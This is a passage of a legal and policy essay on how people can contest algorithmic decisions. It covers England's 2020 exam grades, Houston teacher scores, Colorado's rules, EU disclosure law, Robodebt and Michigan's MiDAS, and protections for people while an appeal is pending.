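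It is debatable whether one person's appeal should reach the lower half of the table. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, limit contestability to decisions about individuals. They leave experts to establish whether a model is reliable across a population, and put the burden of proof on the model's developers and users. This division of labour is sensible, since Joan can't run a validation study. But it works only if someone can act on what the experts find before people like her lose out, and England's exam appeals in 2020 offered no way to do that.

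### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, still wanted grades comparable with earlier years, and teachers tend to predict generously. For each subject, schools therefore sent the exam boards the grade teachers expected each pupil to get and a ranking of pupils from strongest to weakest.

A statistical model worked out how many of each grade the school should receive. It relied mainly on the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. The ranking then determined who got which grade. In classes of more than about 15, the teachers' predicted grades had no effect. They had more influence in smaller classes and determined the grades in very small ones.

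Suppose a pupil called Leila was ranked last in a chemistry class of 25, and her teachers expected her to get a C. If about one in 25 chemistry pupils at her school had failed in previous years, and this year's class had a similar academic record, the model would probably give her a failing grade.

On 13 August, pupils received their results for A-levels, the exams on which university places depend. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Schools could appeal but pupils could not, and the rules allowed no appeal against the model itself. A school could argue that it had sent the wrong data, or that the exam board had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also let schools argue that their past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils, for instance because a boys' school had started admitting girls.

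Leila's school had made no mistake. Its past results were accurate, the teachers had ranked her honestly and the exam board had followed the procedure. Leila objected that other people's results had determined her grade, but no ground of appeal covered that objection.

On results day, Ofqual published a report of more than 300 pages that described the model in detail. A statistician could have used it to show Leila how the model had produced her grade, but nobody who heard appeals had the power to do anything about it. Ofqual also maintained that the involvement of teachers and exam board staff meant the grades were not automated decisions, so she would have had difficulty relying on Article 22 of the GDPR.

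Ministers tried to fix this by widening the grounds for appeal. They promised that pupils could rely on their mock exam results, and on 15 August Ofqual published criteria for this, but withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after four days of public anger that included protests and threats of legal action, Ofqual and the government abandoned the downgrades. Each pupil got the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher. This gave Leila the remedy she could not get through an appeal, but it also sharply raised the share of top grades, which created problems for universities.

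### The Houston teachers who could not check their scores

Ofqual published its method, but the private company SAS treated its code as a trade secret. The school district in Houston, Texas, used SAS software to rate its teachers. The software used test results to compare the progress of each teacher's pupils with that of pupils across the state, and estimated from this how much the teacher had contributed. The district used the scores in deciding whose contracts to end.

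The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and a federal court ruled on the main issues in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The teachers could read general descriptions of the method, but neither they nor the expert they hired could recalculate their scores. The district did not check the scores, so neither a teacher nor the district could have noticed if the software had mixed up two pupils or contained a coding error.

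Mistakes were also hard to correct once a teacher had found them. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score separately. A correction would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too.

Due process entitles a public employee in this position to learn the reasons for her dismissal in enough detail to show that they are mistaken. The court held that a jury could find that the district had not provided that detail, and it allowed the claim to go to trial. It did not order SAS to reveal its code. The judge reasoned that if a public body cannot give its employees a fair procedure while the algorithm stays secret, the remedy is to stop the public body from using the algorithm this way and let the company keep it secret.

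The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to use for dismissals. The court rejected this because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between the policy and a legitimate aim, and even a crude measure of teaching can meet that requirement. The teachers could therefore challenge the scores because nobody could verify them, but not because the software was a poor way to judge teachers.

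The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, so no court decided whether any particular score was wrong. The teachers needed a union, an expert and a federal lawsuit to obtain this settlement.

### Correcting a fact and correcting a score in Colorado

Colorado's Act on automated decisions gives people some access to both the data and the output. A company must correct inaccurate personal data that it used in the decision, but according to ColoradoBiz, employers do not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

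There is a good reason for this distinction. A receipt can show whether a record that Joan received 2,400 for a car is true, but no similar document can verify a prediction that she has a 78% chance of doing something. If people could simply demand a better score, companies would have to negotiate every prediction they made.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, people could see the score and every piece of personal data that the software had used about them. If they corrected any of the data, they could require the company to repeat the decision with the right information. If the company had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word was enough to establish that the data were wrong.

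In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because software gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on his rental history and credit score. The landlord has to tell him the score and which data produced it. If the rental history belongs to another man with the same name, the tenant can have it corrected and ask for a new decision. If all the data are right, he can't demand a lower score and has to ask for a human review instead.

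The draft described two types of review and let the reviewer choose whichever could change the result. If the software may have malfunctioned, the review can mean repairing it and rerunning the case. If the software worked as designed but lacked relevant information, or the case was unusual, the reviewer should consider new evidence from the person appealing.

Two of the examples concern tenants whose landlord refuses to renew their leases. One tenant's record lists violations of the rental agreement, but investigators had cleared her of some of them. The software can't take the investigations into account, so rerunning it would be useless, and the reviewer should read her evidence. The other tenant has no violations and has always paid on time, yet the software predicts that she will not pay. The reviewer should suspect a malfunction and check the software. If the landlord can't repair it,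 the reviewer has to decide the case again from the evidence.

Another example shows how little the draft did about thresholds. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till, and the software refuses her. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that her credit score was below the minimum, and the review ends there. The reviewer does not have to ask whether the minimum is sensible or whether the shopper would be a good customer anyway. Her credit score is the output of another company's model, but the store treats it as an input, which its software read correctly.

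The draft recognised complaints that the software considered the wrong factors, but it grouped them with cases of missing information. The usual response was therefore to look at the person's own evidence. A tenant could win an appeal this way while the landlord kept using the same factor for everyone else.

These examples show the department's thinking but may not match the final law. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the October draft refined the provisions on disclosure and human review. The rules the department adopted in November let people request the data used in a decision and ask for corrections, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable needs specific evidence.

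### What European law makes organisations disclose

The main European case on disclosure began when a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing ten euros a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances too weak. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

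In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula or a technical description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

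It also limited how companies can use claims of trade secrecy. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. This seems a better compromise than the one in Houston, where the only choice was between keeping the secret and giving up the scores. But the authority or court has to understand the material well enough to know what the customer would need from it.

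A Spanish case went further, though under a different law. Electricity suppliers in Spain use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a group that campaigns for public transparency, believed the program was rejecting people who qualified and asked for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code.

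Source code is useful for examining a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed legal criteria. A lawyer and a programmer can compare the code with the statute and find the line where they differ. Code is much less informative when a model has learned its criteria from data, because the reasons for a score then lie in thousands or millions of numbers. Civio won its case under freedom of information law. A household that loses its discount can use whatever Civio finds, but it still needs an appeal body that will consider those findings.

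Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

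Article 86 does not require that the decision be solely automated, so an officer's signature would not defeat a claim by someone like Joan. It gives her a right to an explanation but no new right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so organisations will probably argue that it has to wait until then too.

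### Why an explanation may not show that a decision was wrong

The Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells a person what change in the data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote trace the popularity of counterfactual explanations to a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who argued that they could help people contest decisions. Two papers from 2026 dispute how much these explanations help.

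Suppose Omar applies for a loan. The bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%, and its model gives Omar 77%. The bank tells him: "With 200 more income a month, you would have passed." Omar now knows how to pass next time. He doesn't know whether the refusal was wrong, because he could receive the same message in all of these situations:

- The bank has his income as 1,900, which is correct, and 77% of people in his circumstances do repay. The refusal follows the bank's policy.
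- He earns 2,150, but the bank missed his evening job. The correct figure would have put him over the threshold.
- His income really is 1,900, but he lives in his parents' house and pays no rent. The model has no field for this, and people like him repay 88% of the time.

The wording could help him a little in the second situation. If the bank had written "with an income of 2,100 you would have passed", Omar would have realised that he already earned more. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a woman's mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income. She might discover the error if the explanation mentioned the ratio, but the bank could instead have told her that a larger deposit would have been enough. They conclude that it's much simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are right.

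Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the argument more formally. Ideally, a bank would lend to exactly those people who will repay. It can't know who they are, so it adopts a policy of lending if *p(x)* > *τ*, where *x* is the applicant's true circumstances, *p(x)* is the actual chance that someone in those circumstances repays, and *τ* is the threshold. In practice, the bank has only an estimate of *p* and a record of *x*, and both may be wrong. Omar therefore has grounds to overturn the refusal if the bank's own policy would require it to lend to him given the true *p* and *x*, or if he would in fact repay.

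An explanation describes the estimate, so it can prove neither. Omar may find it absurd that a difference of 200 a month decides whether he is approved. If he is right that the bank should treat him the same as a nearly identical applicant with 2,100, then it decided one of the two cases wrongly, but the mistake may have been approving the other applicant.

Explanations that list which factors raised or lowered a score have the same problem. If the list shows that asking for a bigger loan improved an applicant's chances, the model probably has a flaw. But most models have flaws, and the result for this applicant may still be right.

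Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give Omar better grounds. The simplest is proof that the bank's data about him are wrong, plus a chance to correct them and see whether the result changes. This would resolve the second situation above.

Omar could also submit relevant facts that the model ignored, such as his free housing. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who considers more information will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who considers less. This supports letting people add evidence, but an appeal differs somewhat from the situation in the proof because Omar chooses what to send. The bank will hear about his free housing but probably not about his gambling. A reviewer has to allow for this and may ask her own questions.

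The third kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse Omar and 30 approve him. If the bank's policy requires a refusal, 30 of the models are wrong, and if it requires approval, 70 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him, provided his data are correct.

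If 30% of the 100 models disagree with a decision, that is a weak reason to reverse it but a better reason to have a person review it carefully. Agreement among all 100 would not prove much either, since they may have learned from the same misleading data.

Huang and Grote judge explanations somewhat more favorably because they require less of them. They distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this choice of standard. A counterfactual that looks odd may be a fair reason for the bank to check Omar's case even though it can't show that he should get the loan.

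Counterfactual explanations are most useful for showing discrimination. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he needs little further evidence to demand a review, even if another year of experience would also have been enough. But both explanations would be true, and an employer is unlikely to volunteer the one about race when it could give him the one about experience.

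Even an honest employer might not know which explanation to give. Huang and Grote point out that a model could reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. To rule out discrimination, the employer has to test changes to each characteristic separately and in combination. That means seven possible changes for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

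### Letting people ask their own questions

Defenders of explanation can reply that the problem is who chooses the explanation. Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, and a company can provide them without revealing how its model works. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the system and the law. Someone who suspects he was rejected for a job because of a personality test could then ask about the test, instead of only being told that a doctorate would have helped.

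Stewart proposes a similar right in more detail. After an unfavourable decision, the person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same software version that made the decision. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring tool with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would not win her the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference. It might argue that the job needs recent training, and a reviewer could then judge whether that was true.

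Such tests would make it much easier to challenge an output. They would help less with challenging a threshold, because Maria can discover where it is without learning why the employer set it there. They also wouldn't help Leila, whose complaint was already clear from the published model.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people much of this. A right to express one's point of view could include submitting new evidence, and a right to an explanation could include testing the model. The first reading is quite natural. A duty to train dozens of alternative models and report how often they disagree is harder to find in the GDPR, and the Court of Justice has not required one.

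### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Companies are right to worry about test access, because anyone who asks a model enough questions can start to reconstruct it. The answers may also reveal information about other people whose data went into it. Huang and Grote accept that this requires a limit on the number of questions, even though the limit might stop Omar from asking a useful one. Stewart suggests 50, of which a standard set of 10 to 15 would cover the main protected characteristics. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a person's own data, because a bank reveals little about its model by telling Omar that it has his income as 1,900.

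The objection that disclosure invites gaming is stronger for some decisions than for others. If Omar learns that the bank wants more income and finds a better job, the bank has no reason to complain. But if benefit claimants learn that the software ignores deposits below 1,000, someone committing fraud can hide 2,400 by splitting it into three payments of 800. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems. Similarly, an agency could show the threshold to Joan's reviewer without publishing it, and still tell Joan which deposit caused the problem. Huang and Grote also worry about fairness, because people who are already well off tend to be better at using such information to improve their scores.

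Stewart warns that a company might also make its software behave well when it detects a test, as car makers did with emissions tests. He suggests that regulators make unannounced checks.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody seems to have good figures. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Case workers would be expensive, and so would training many models to check one. Some critics also see a double standard, since a bank manager who refused a loan 30 years ago did not have to show the applicant whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

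Stewart replies that people can at least question a manager under oath, but they can examine software only if they are allowed to test it. Testing is also more precise, and a fault it reveals may affect many other people. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it lacks the resources to let people contest it.

That seems right for a dismissal or the loss of a home, but too strict for a store card. The costs also differ greatly between the four kinds of challenge. Showing people their data and rerunning a corrected case is usually cheap, although it wasn't with the system Houston bought. Testing a threshold or a whole model costs far more, and repeating the tests for each appellant would be wasteful. An organisation could test once and give the results to every reviewer, but a reviewer who finds the threshold indefensible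 needs the power to say so.

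## Whether a fresh human decision is enough

Joan would not need any of this access if her reviewer could ignore the software. A reviewer who makes a *fresh decision* (lawyers say "de novo") decides the case again on the evidence, without deferring to the first result. Joan shows the receipt for the car, the reviewer finds that her income is below the limit, and the agency resumes her payments without anyone having to find out why the software gave her a score of 78.

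The argument for stopping there has two premises. The first is that the purpose of an appeal is to get the outcome right. Joan wants her 900 a month, and her right to it depends on whether her income is below the limit, not on how good the model is or whether the agency chose a poor threshold. The second premise is that a competent fresh decision gets the outcome right even if the first involved a wrong record, a bad score or a careless officer, as long as the new decision doesn't rely on any of them. If both premises are true, examining the automated step only delays the answer.

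Australia's federal tribunal has worked in roughly this way since the 1970s. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the official, may consider evidence the official never had, and must reach the "correct or preferable" decision. A court usually checks only whether the official acted lawfully, and sends an unlawful decision back to the agency.

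A fresh decision has considerable practical advantages. The reviewer needs no statistician and doesn't have to fight the agency's supplier over trade secrets. The method works even for a model that nobody can explain, and the agency can replace the model without changing the appeal. Most people who apply to the Australian tribunal have no lawyer, and an appeal about a social security payment is free. In the 11 months to May 2024, the median case about Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took 16 weeks, but the median immigration case took 127 weeks.

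### Evidence, selection and rankings

A fresh decision can still go wrong if the reviewer relies on evidence the software produced. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The software took the tax office's record of their income over a longer period, divided it equally between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

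Suppose Mia earned 1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. If the tax office has only her total of 13,000 for the year, the software spreads it over 26 fortnights and gets 500 for each. Mia now appears to have hidden 500 in every fortnight of her claim. A reviewer who trusts the average will reach the same wrong result, even without looking at the software.

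Defenders of fresh decisions can reasonably reply that Mia can bring her payslips and the reviewer can insist that the agency prove the debt. An average doesn't prove what she earned in any particular fortnight, so she should win even if she has lost the payslips.

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which tribunal members questioned averaging as a basis for a debt, and about 114 in which they accepted it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a later inquiry found the members had not considered the relevant legislation in those 114 decisions. The people affected got a fresh decision, but it probably repeated the software's mistake.

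The software also chose whom to investigate, and a fresh decision can't undo that. Some people responded to Robodebt letters with accurate payslips, which showed a real overpayment. They sought compensation alongside people with false debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a federal judge, Murphy (2021), thought their claims would probably fail. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, another judge, Beach (2026), approved a new settlement in June 2026 that also gives them nothing.

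This seems right about the debts, because a person who owes money still owes it even if the agency finds out by luck. But unequal selection can be a wrong in itself. Suppose 1,000 people in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south claim a benefit, and the agency has overpaid 50 in each area. The software picks 800 northern and 200 southern claims for review, and within each area it does no better than chance. Officers then find 40 overpayments in the north and 10 in the south.

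A fresh decision would uphold all 50 debts because they are real, yet an overpaid northerner was four times as likely to have to repay. Another 760 northerners went through an enquiry that found nothing, so they have no decision to appeal against. This may be a matter for discrimination law rather than for an appeal about a debt, but a discrimination claim needs figures for the whole city, which a fresh decision on one person's debt will never produce.

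Rankings cause a different problem. Priya, the applicant the software ranked 43rd of 87, could ask a reviewer to read her application afresh. The reviewer might find it excellent, but the employer interviews only ten people, so the reviewer can't tell whether she belongs among them without reading other applications. If 30 rejected applicants appeal and reviewers think all of them good enough, the employer has 40 candidates for ten interviews. England's exam grades in 2020 raised the same problem, because the model gave each school a fixed set of grades to share out among its students.

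The employer could easily add an eleventh interview for Priya. That solution works when an organisation can readily provide more of something, but not for a single promotion or the last place on a course. In those cases the reviewer has to compare the candidates again, and if the ranking was unsound, it would be better to redo it once than to repeat the comparison in every appeal.

### The people who never appeal

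Even a perfect reviewer can help only the people who appeal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal, reviewers see 50 of those decisions. If 80% of those appeals succeed, reviewers correct 40 decisions and leave 960 in place, including 950 that were never appealed.

Better reviews or more appeals would still leave most of the errors uncorrected. If all 50 appeals succeeded, 950 decisions would still be wrong, and if twice as many people appealed, reviewers would correct only 80. But suppose 600 of the errors come from one faulty rule, such as one that treats the sale of a possession as income. A single appeal that exposed the rule could lead the agency to correct all 600.

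The small number of successful appeals can also mislead managers. They see 40 reversals in 10,000 decisions, or 0.4%, when the real error rate is 10%.

One reply is that people who don't appeal have made their choice, and that an agency must eventually be able to treat its decisions as final. This has some force if the sum is small and the person understood the decision, but much less if she never learned what the agency had counted against her, or if she believed an official letter saying she owed money.

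Joan's reviewer certainly shouldn't have to audit the agency, so there is a better case for leaving the search for system faults to auditors, ombudsmen and courts. But reviewers may be the first to see a fault, and an auditor can act on what they have seen only if somebody passes it on. Sir Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia whom the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, thought that tribunals existed partly to improve the decisions agencies make in the first place. In Robodebt, the tribunal found the fault early, but the department continued the scheme.

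### Robodebt in the tribunal

The department's lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Before Robodebt, officers examined the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked employers for information. Under Robodebt, people received an automatic letter and had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, or if the department rejected their explanation, it recorded a debt and added a 10% fee. It took the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

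People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a fresh decision. In March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, put several legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing, but it sent nobody. Its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and he set the decision aside.

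According to Murphy, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. Kyrou writes that the department did not appeal against such rulings or mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases, and that it kept averaging because tribunal members did not all agree. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so claimants could not easily learn that others had won with the same argument. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

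Some of the people who could have acted didn't know about the rulings. Nobody had told the head of the department. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry her staff of 400 could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. Even if they couldn't, a one-page summary of the decisions on averaging would have been enough.

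A court case finally ended Robodebt. On 27 November 2019, in the test case *Amato*, the government agreed to a declaration by the Federal Court that an averaged debt was invalid. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under a later government, the scheme ended only in 2020, after the court had found it unlawful in late 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million of it. Murphy concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

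### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, most people never reached a tribunal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the financial pressure behind it. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor thought it might have missed millions in overpayments.

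Michigan also averaged income. Employers reported a worker's wages by quarter, and the agency spread them over every week of the quarter. A person who lost her job halfway through could therefore appear to have earned wages while she claimed benefits.

Carr lists the consequences as seized tax refunds, deductions from wages, repossessed cars and homes lost to foreclosure. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal faced a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

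The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, after years of public criticism, and later reviewed the computer's past decisions. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in the first batch. This 93% error rate led a member of Congress, Sander Levin, to demand a review of all the other cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The rate applies only to that batch, although Carr gives it as the error rate of the whole system.

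*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 cases and that the agency reviewed another 62,784 in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed the fraud finding in 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided by itself, and in 44% of the 22,589 cases in which an investigator had been involved. That makes about 44,000 reversals, nearly nine times the number of cases resolved on appeal.

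In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they had no right to but had not tried to cheat. The agency was therefore wrong to find fraud, though not always wrong to find an overpayment.

The 44% is a reason not to rely on human involvement alone, because a person had already worked on each of those cases. The investigators weren't necessarily careless, since they may have received the harder cases, but they often worked from the same averaged wages. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals so far to averaging, which the federal Department of Labor had by then disallowed. Another 15% followed from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant, and only 0.5% happened because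 the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

Michigan's review was a series of fresh human decisions. It corrected so many errors because the agency reviewed the case of everyone it had accused, whether or not they had appealed.

### From one appeal to every similar case

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people who challenge an AI system's decision need remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". A reviewer who decides only Joan's case can usually fix only her outcome, but other people can order broader remedies.

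| Remedy | Who could order it | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening like cases | The agency, its minister or governor, a legislature, or a court that approves a settlement | The agency may not find everyone, and a refund may not cover the loss |
| Publishing rulings | The head of the tribunal, or a legislature that makes publication a duty | The agency may disagree with the ruling, and old decisions stand |
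| Reporting faults | A legislature, or the head of the agency for its own staff; an ombudsman can recommend it | The people who receive the report may do nothing |
| Class action | Affected people start it, and a court decides it or approves a settlement | It takes years and needs lawyers willing to bear the risk |
| Suspending the tool | The agency, its minister, a legislature or a court; in the EU, also a data protection authority | Decisions already made stay in force |

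Whether a fresh decision is enough depends largely on what the reviewer records. Suppose Joan's reviewer finds that her income is below the limit. If he also records that the software classed the sale of a car as income, the agency can look for other claims with the same mistake. Without that note, it wouldn't know what to search for. He can write the note in one sentence, without understanding the model. But if the fault lies in the threshold or the model itself, a note is not enough, and somebody has to examine the system.

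Reopening similar cases most helps people who never appealed, but it often happens late. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) asked the public to help find about 500 people who still hadn't claimed their refunds, more than three years after the computer had stopped deciding cases.

A government may also have a financial reason to delay. Michigan Public reported that the state's fund of penalties and interest had grown from slightly over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

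Australia concentrated on publication and reporting. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations, and a new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Kyrou described the new tribunal's planned powers while the legislation was still before Parliament. The president would have to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and tell ministers about systemic problems. The president could also send an important case to a senior panel, whose ruling most other members would have to consider in similar cases. The tribunal could compel the department to attend a hearing. Kyrou thought these powers would probably have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, but he accepted that a department could settle a test case to avoid a ruling.

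Later events suggest that this was somewhat optimistic. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating another group of debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. A ruling from the new senior panel might carry more weight, but publication can't resolve a disagreement with a ruling the department already knew about. If neither side changes its position, a court has to decide.

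The Ombudsman also wants agencies to tell their senior managers every quarter how often the tribunal overturns their decisions, and to include cases they settle. Including settled cases is sensible, because an agency that settles every strong case against it could otherwise report a low overturn rate while the fault remained.

Class actions can reach people who never appealed, but they are slow. The Robodebt action settled for 112 million dollars in 2021, on top of the refunds. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case if the claimants' law firm had not agreed to be paid only if it won. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was illegal or had not cared. In 2026, Beach set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a new one of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation.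 Many people can choose a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, and the rest may wait until July 2028 for an individual assessment. In Michigan, about 3,000 people waited almost nine years for a settlement of 20 million dollars, which a court approved in January 2024.

Suspending the tool prevents new errors while people argue about the old ones. If an agency's software causes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, every month of delay adds about 83. The decision to suspend should depend more on why appeals succeed than on how many do. If 29 people win for unrelated reasons, the agency may just be making ordinary mistakes. The 29 or so early rulings on Robodebt all rejected the same method, which the department was using on hundreds of thousands of people, so they were a strong reason to suspend it.

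Stopping the software completely can also do harm, because it may approve payments too, and people who did nothing wrong would have to wait for their money. The agency can often suspend only the harmful part. Michigan kept investigating fraud but required trained staff to decide every case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that made this and other changes binding. Trained staff alone would not have corrected the averaging of wages, so the agency also agreed to obtain records of what a person had earned each week.

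## Ways to suspend harm while an appeal is pending

Even a perfect review takes time, and someone has to go without the disputed money until there is a ruling. Pausing the decision lets Joan keep her 900 a month during the appeal, which shifts that burden from her to the agency without settling who is right.

There are several ways to arrange this, and a few substitutes for a pause.

| Form | Who must act | When | Who bears the loss in the meantime |
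|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in advance | The decision-maker sends it | Before the decision takes effect | The decision-maker, until the notice period ends |
| Automatic pause | The person files an appeal | By the appeal deadline | The decision-maker |
| Stay on application | The person asks, and a judge or official has to agree | As soon as possible | The person, until someone grants the stay |
| Continued payment with recoupment | The person appeals, and sometimes has to ask for the payment too | Often within about ten days | The payer at first, then the person if she loses |
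| Money held by a third party | Whoever has the money hands it over | When the dispute starts | Both sides, since neither can spend it |
| Partial restriction | The decision-maker chooses a milder measure | When the decision takes effect | Both sides, in part |
| Fast ruling | The reviewer decides quickly | Within hours or days | The person, but only briefly |
| Compensation | The person usually has to claim it | After she wins | The person, until the money arrives |

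In practice, rules often combine these forms. American benefit agencies, for example, usually have to send notice before reducing or stopping payments, and a prompt appeal then keeps the payments going.

### Continued benefits in the United States

The American rules go back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it ended their payments. They could object in writing to a more senior official, but they could get a hearing only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held that due process required a hearing before payments ended, mainly because an eligible person might lose the means to live while waiting. Having to find money for food and rent every day also makes it harder for someone to challenge an agency.

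The hearing could be fairly informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak in person, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she had one. The Court accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never get the money back.

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, now has detailed rules for continuing services during an appeal. The agency must normally send notice at least 10 days before it reduces or ends a patient's services. If the patient asks for a hearing before the date of the change, the services continue until the hearing decision. If she loses, the agency may recover the cost of the services she received while waiting. Suppose the agency writes on 20 March that it will end a patient's home care on 1 April. If she asks for a hearing on 31 March, her care continues until the decision.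 If she asks on 5 April, the agency may restore the care but generally doesn't have to.

Under one exception, the agency can shorten the notice to five days if it has facts that indicate probable fraud. It should verify those facts through other sources if possible. A fraud score of 78 is a prediction and hardly counts as a fact, so an agency that relied on the score alone should not be able to use the shorter period.

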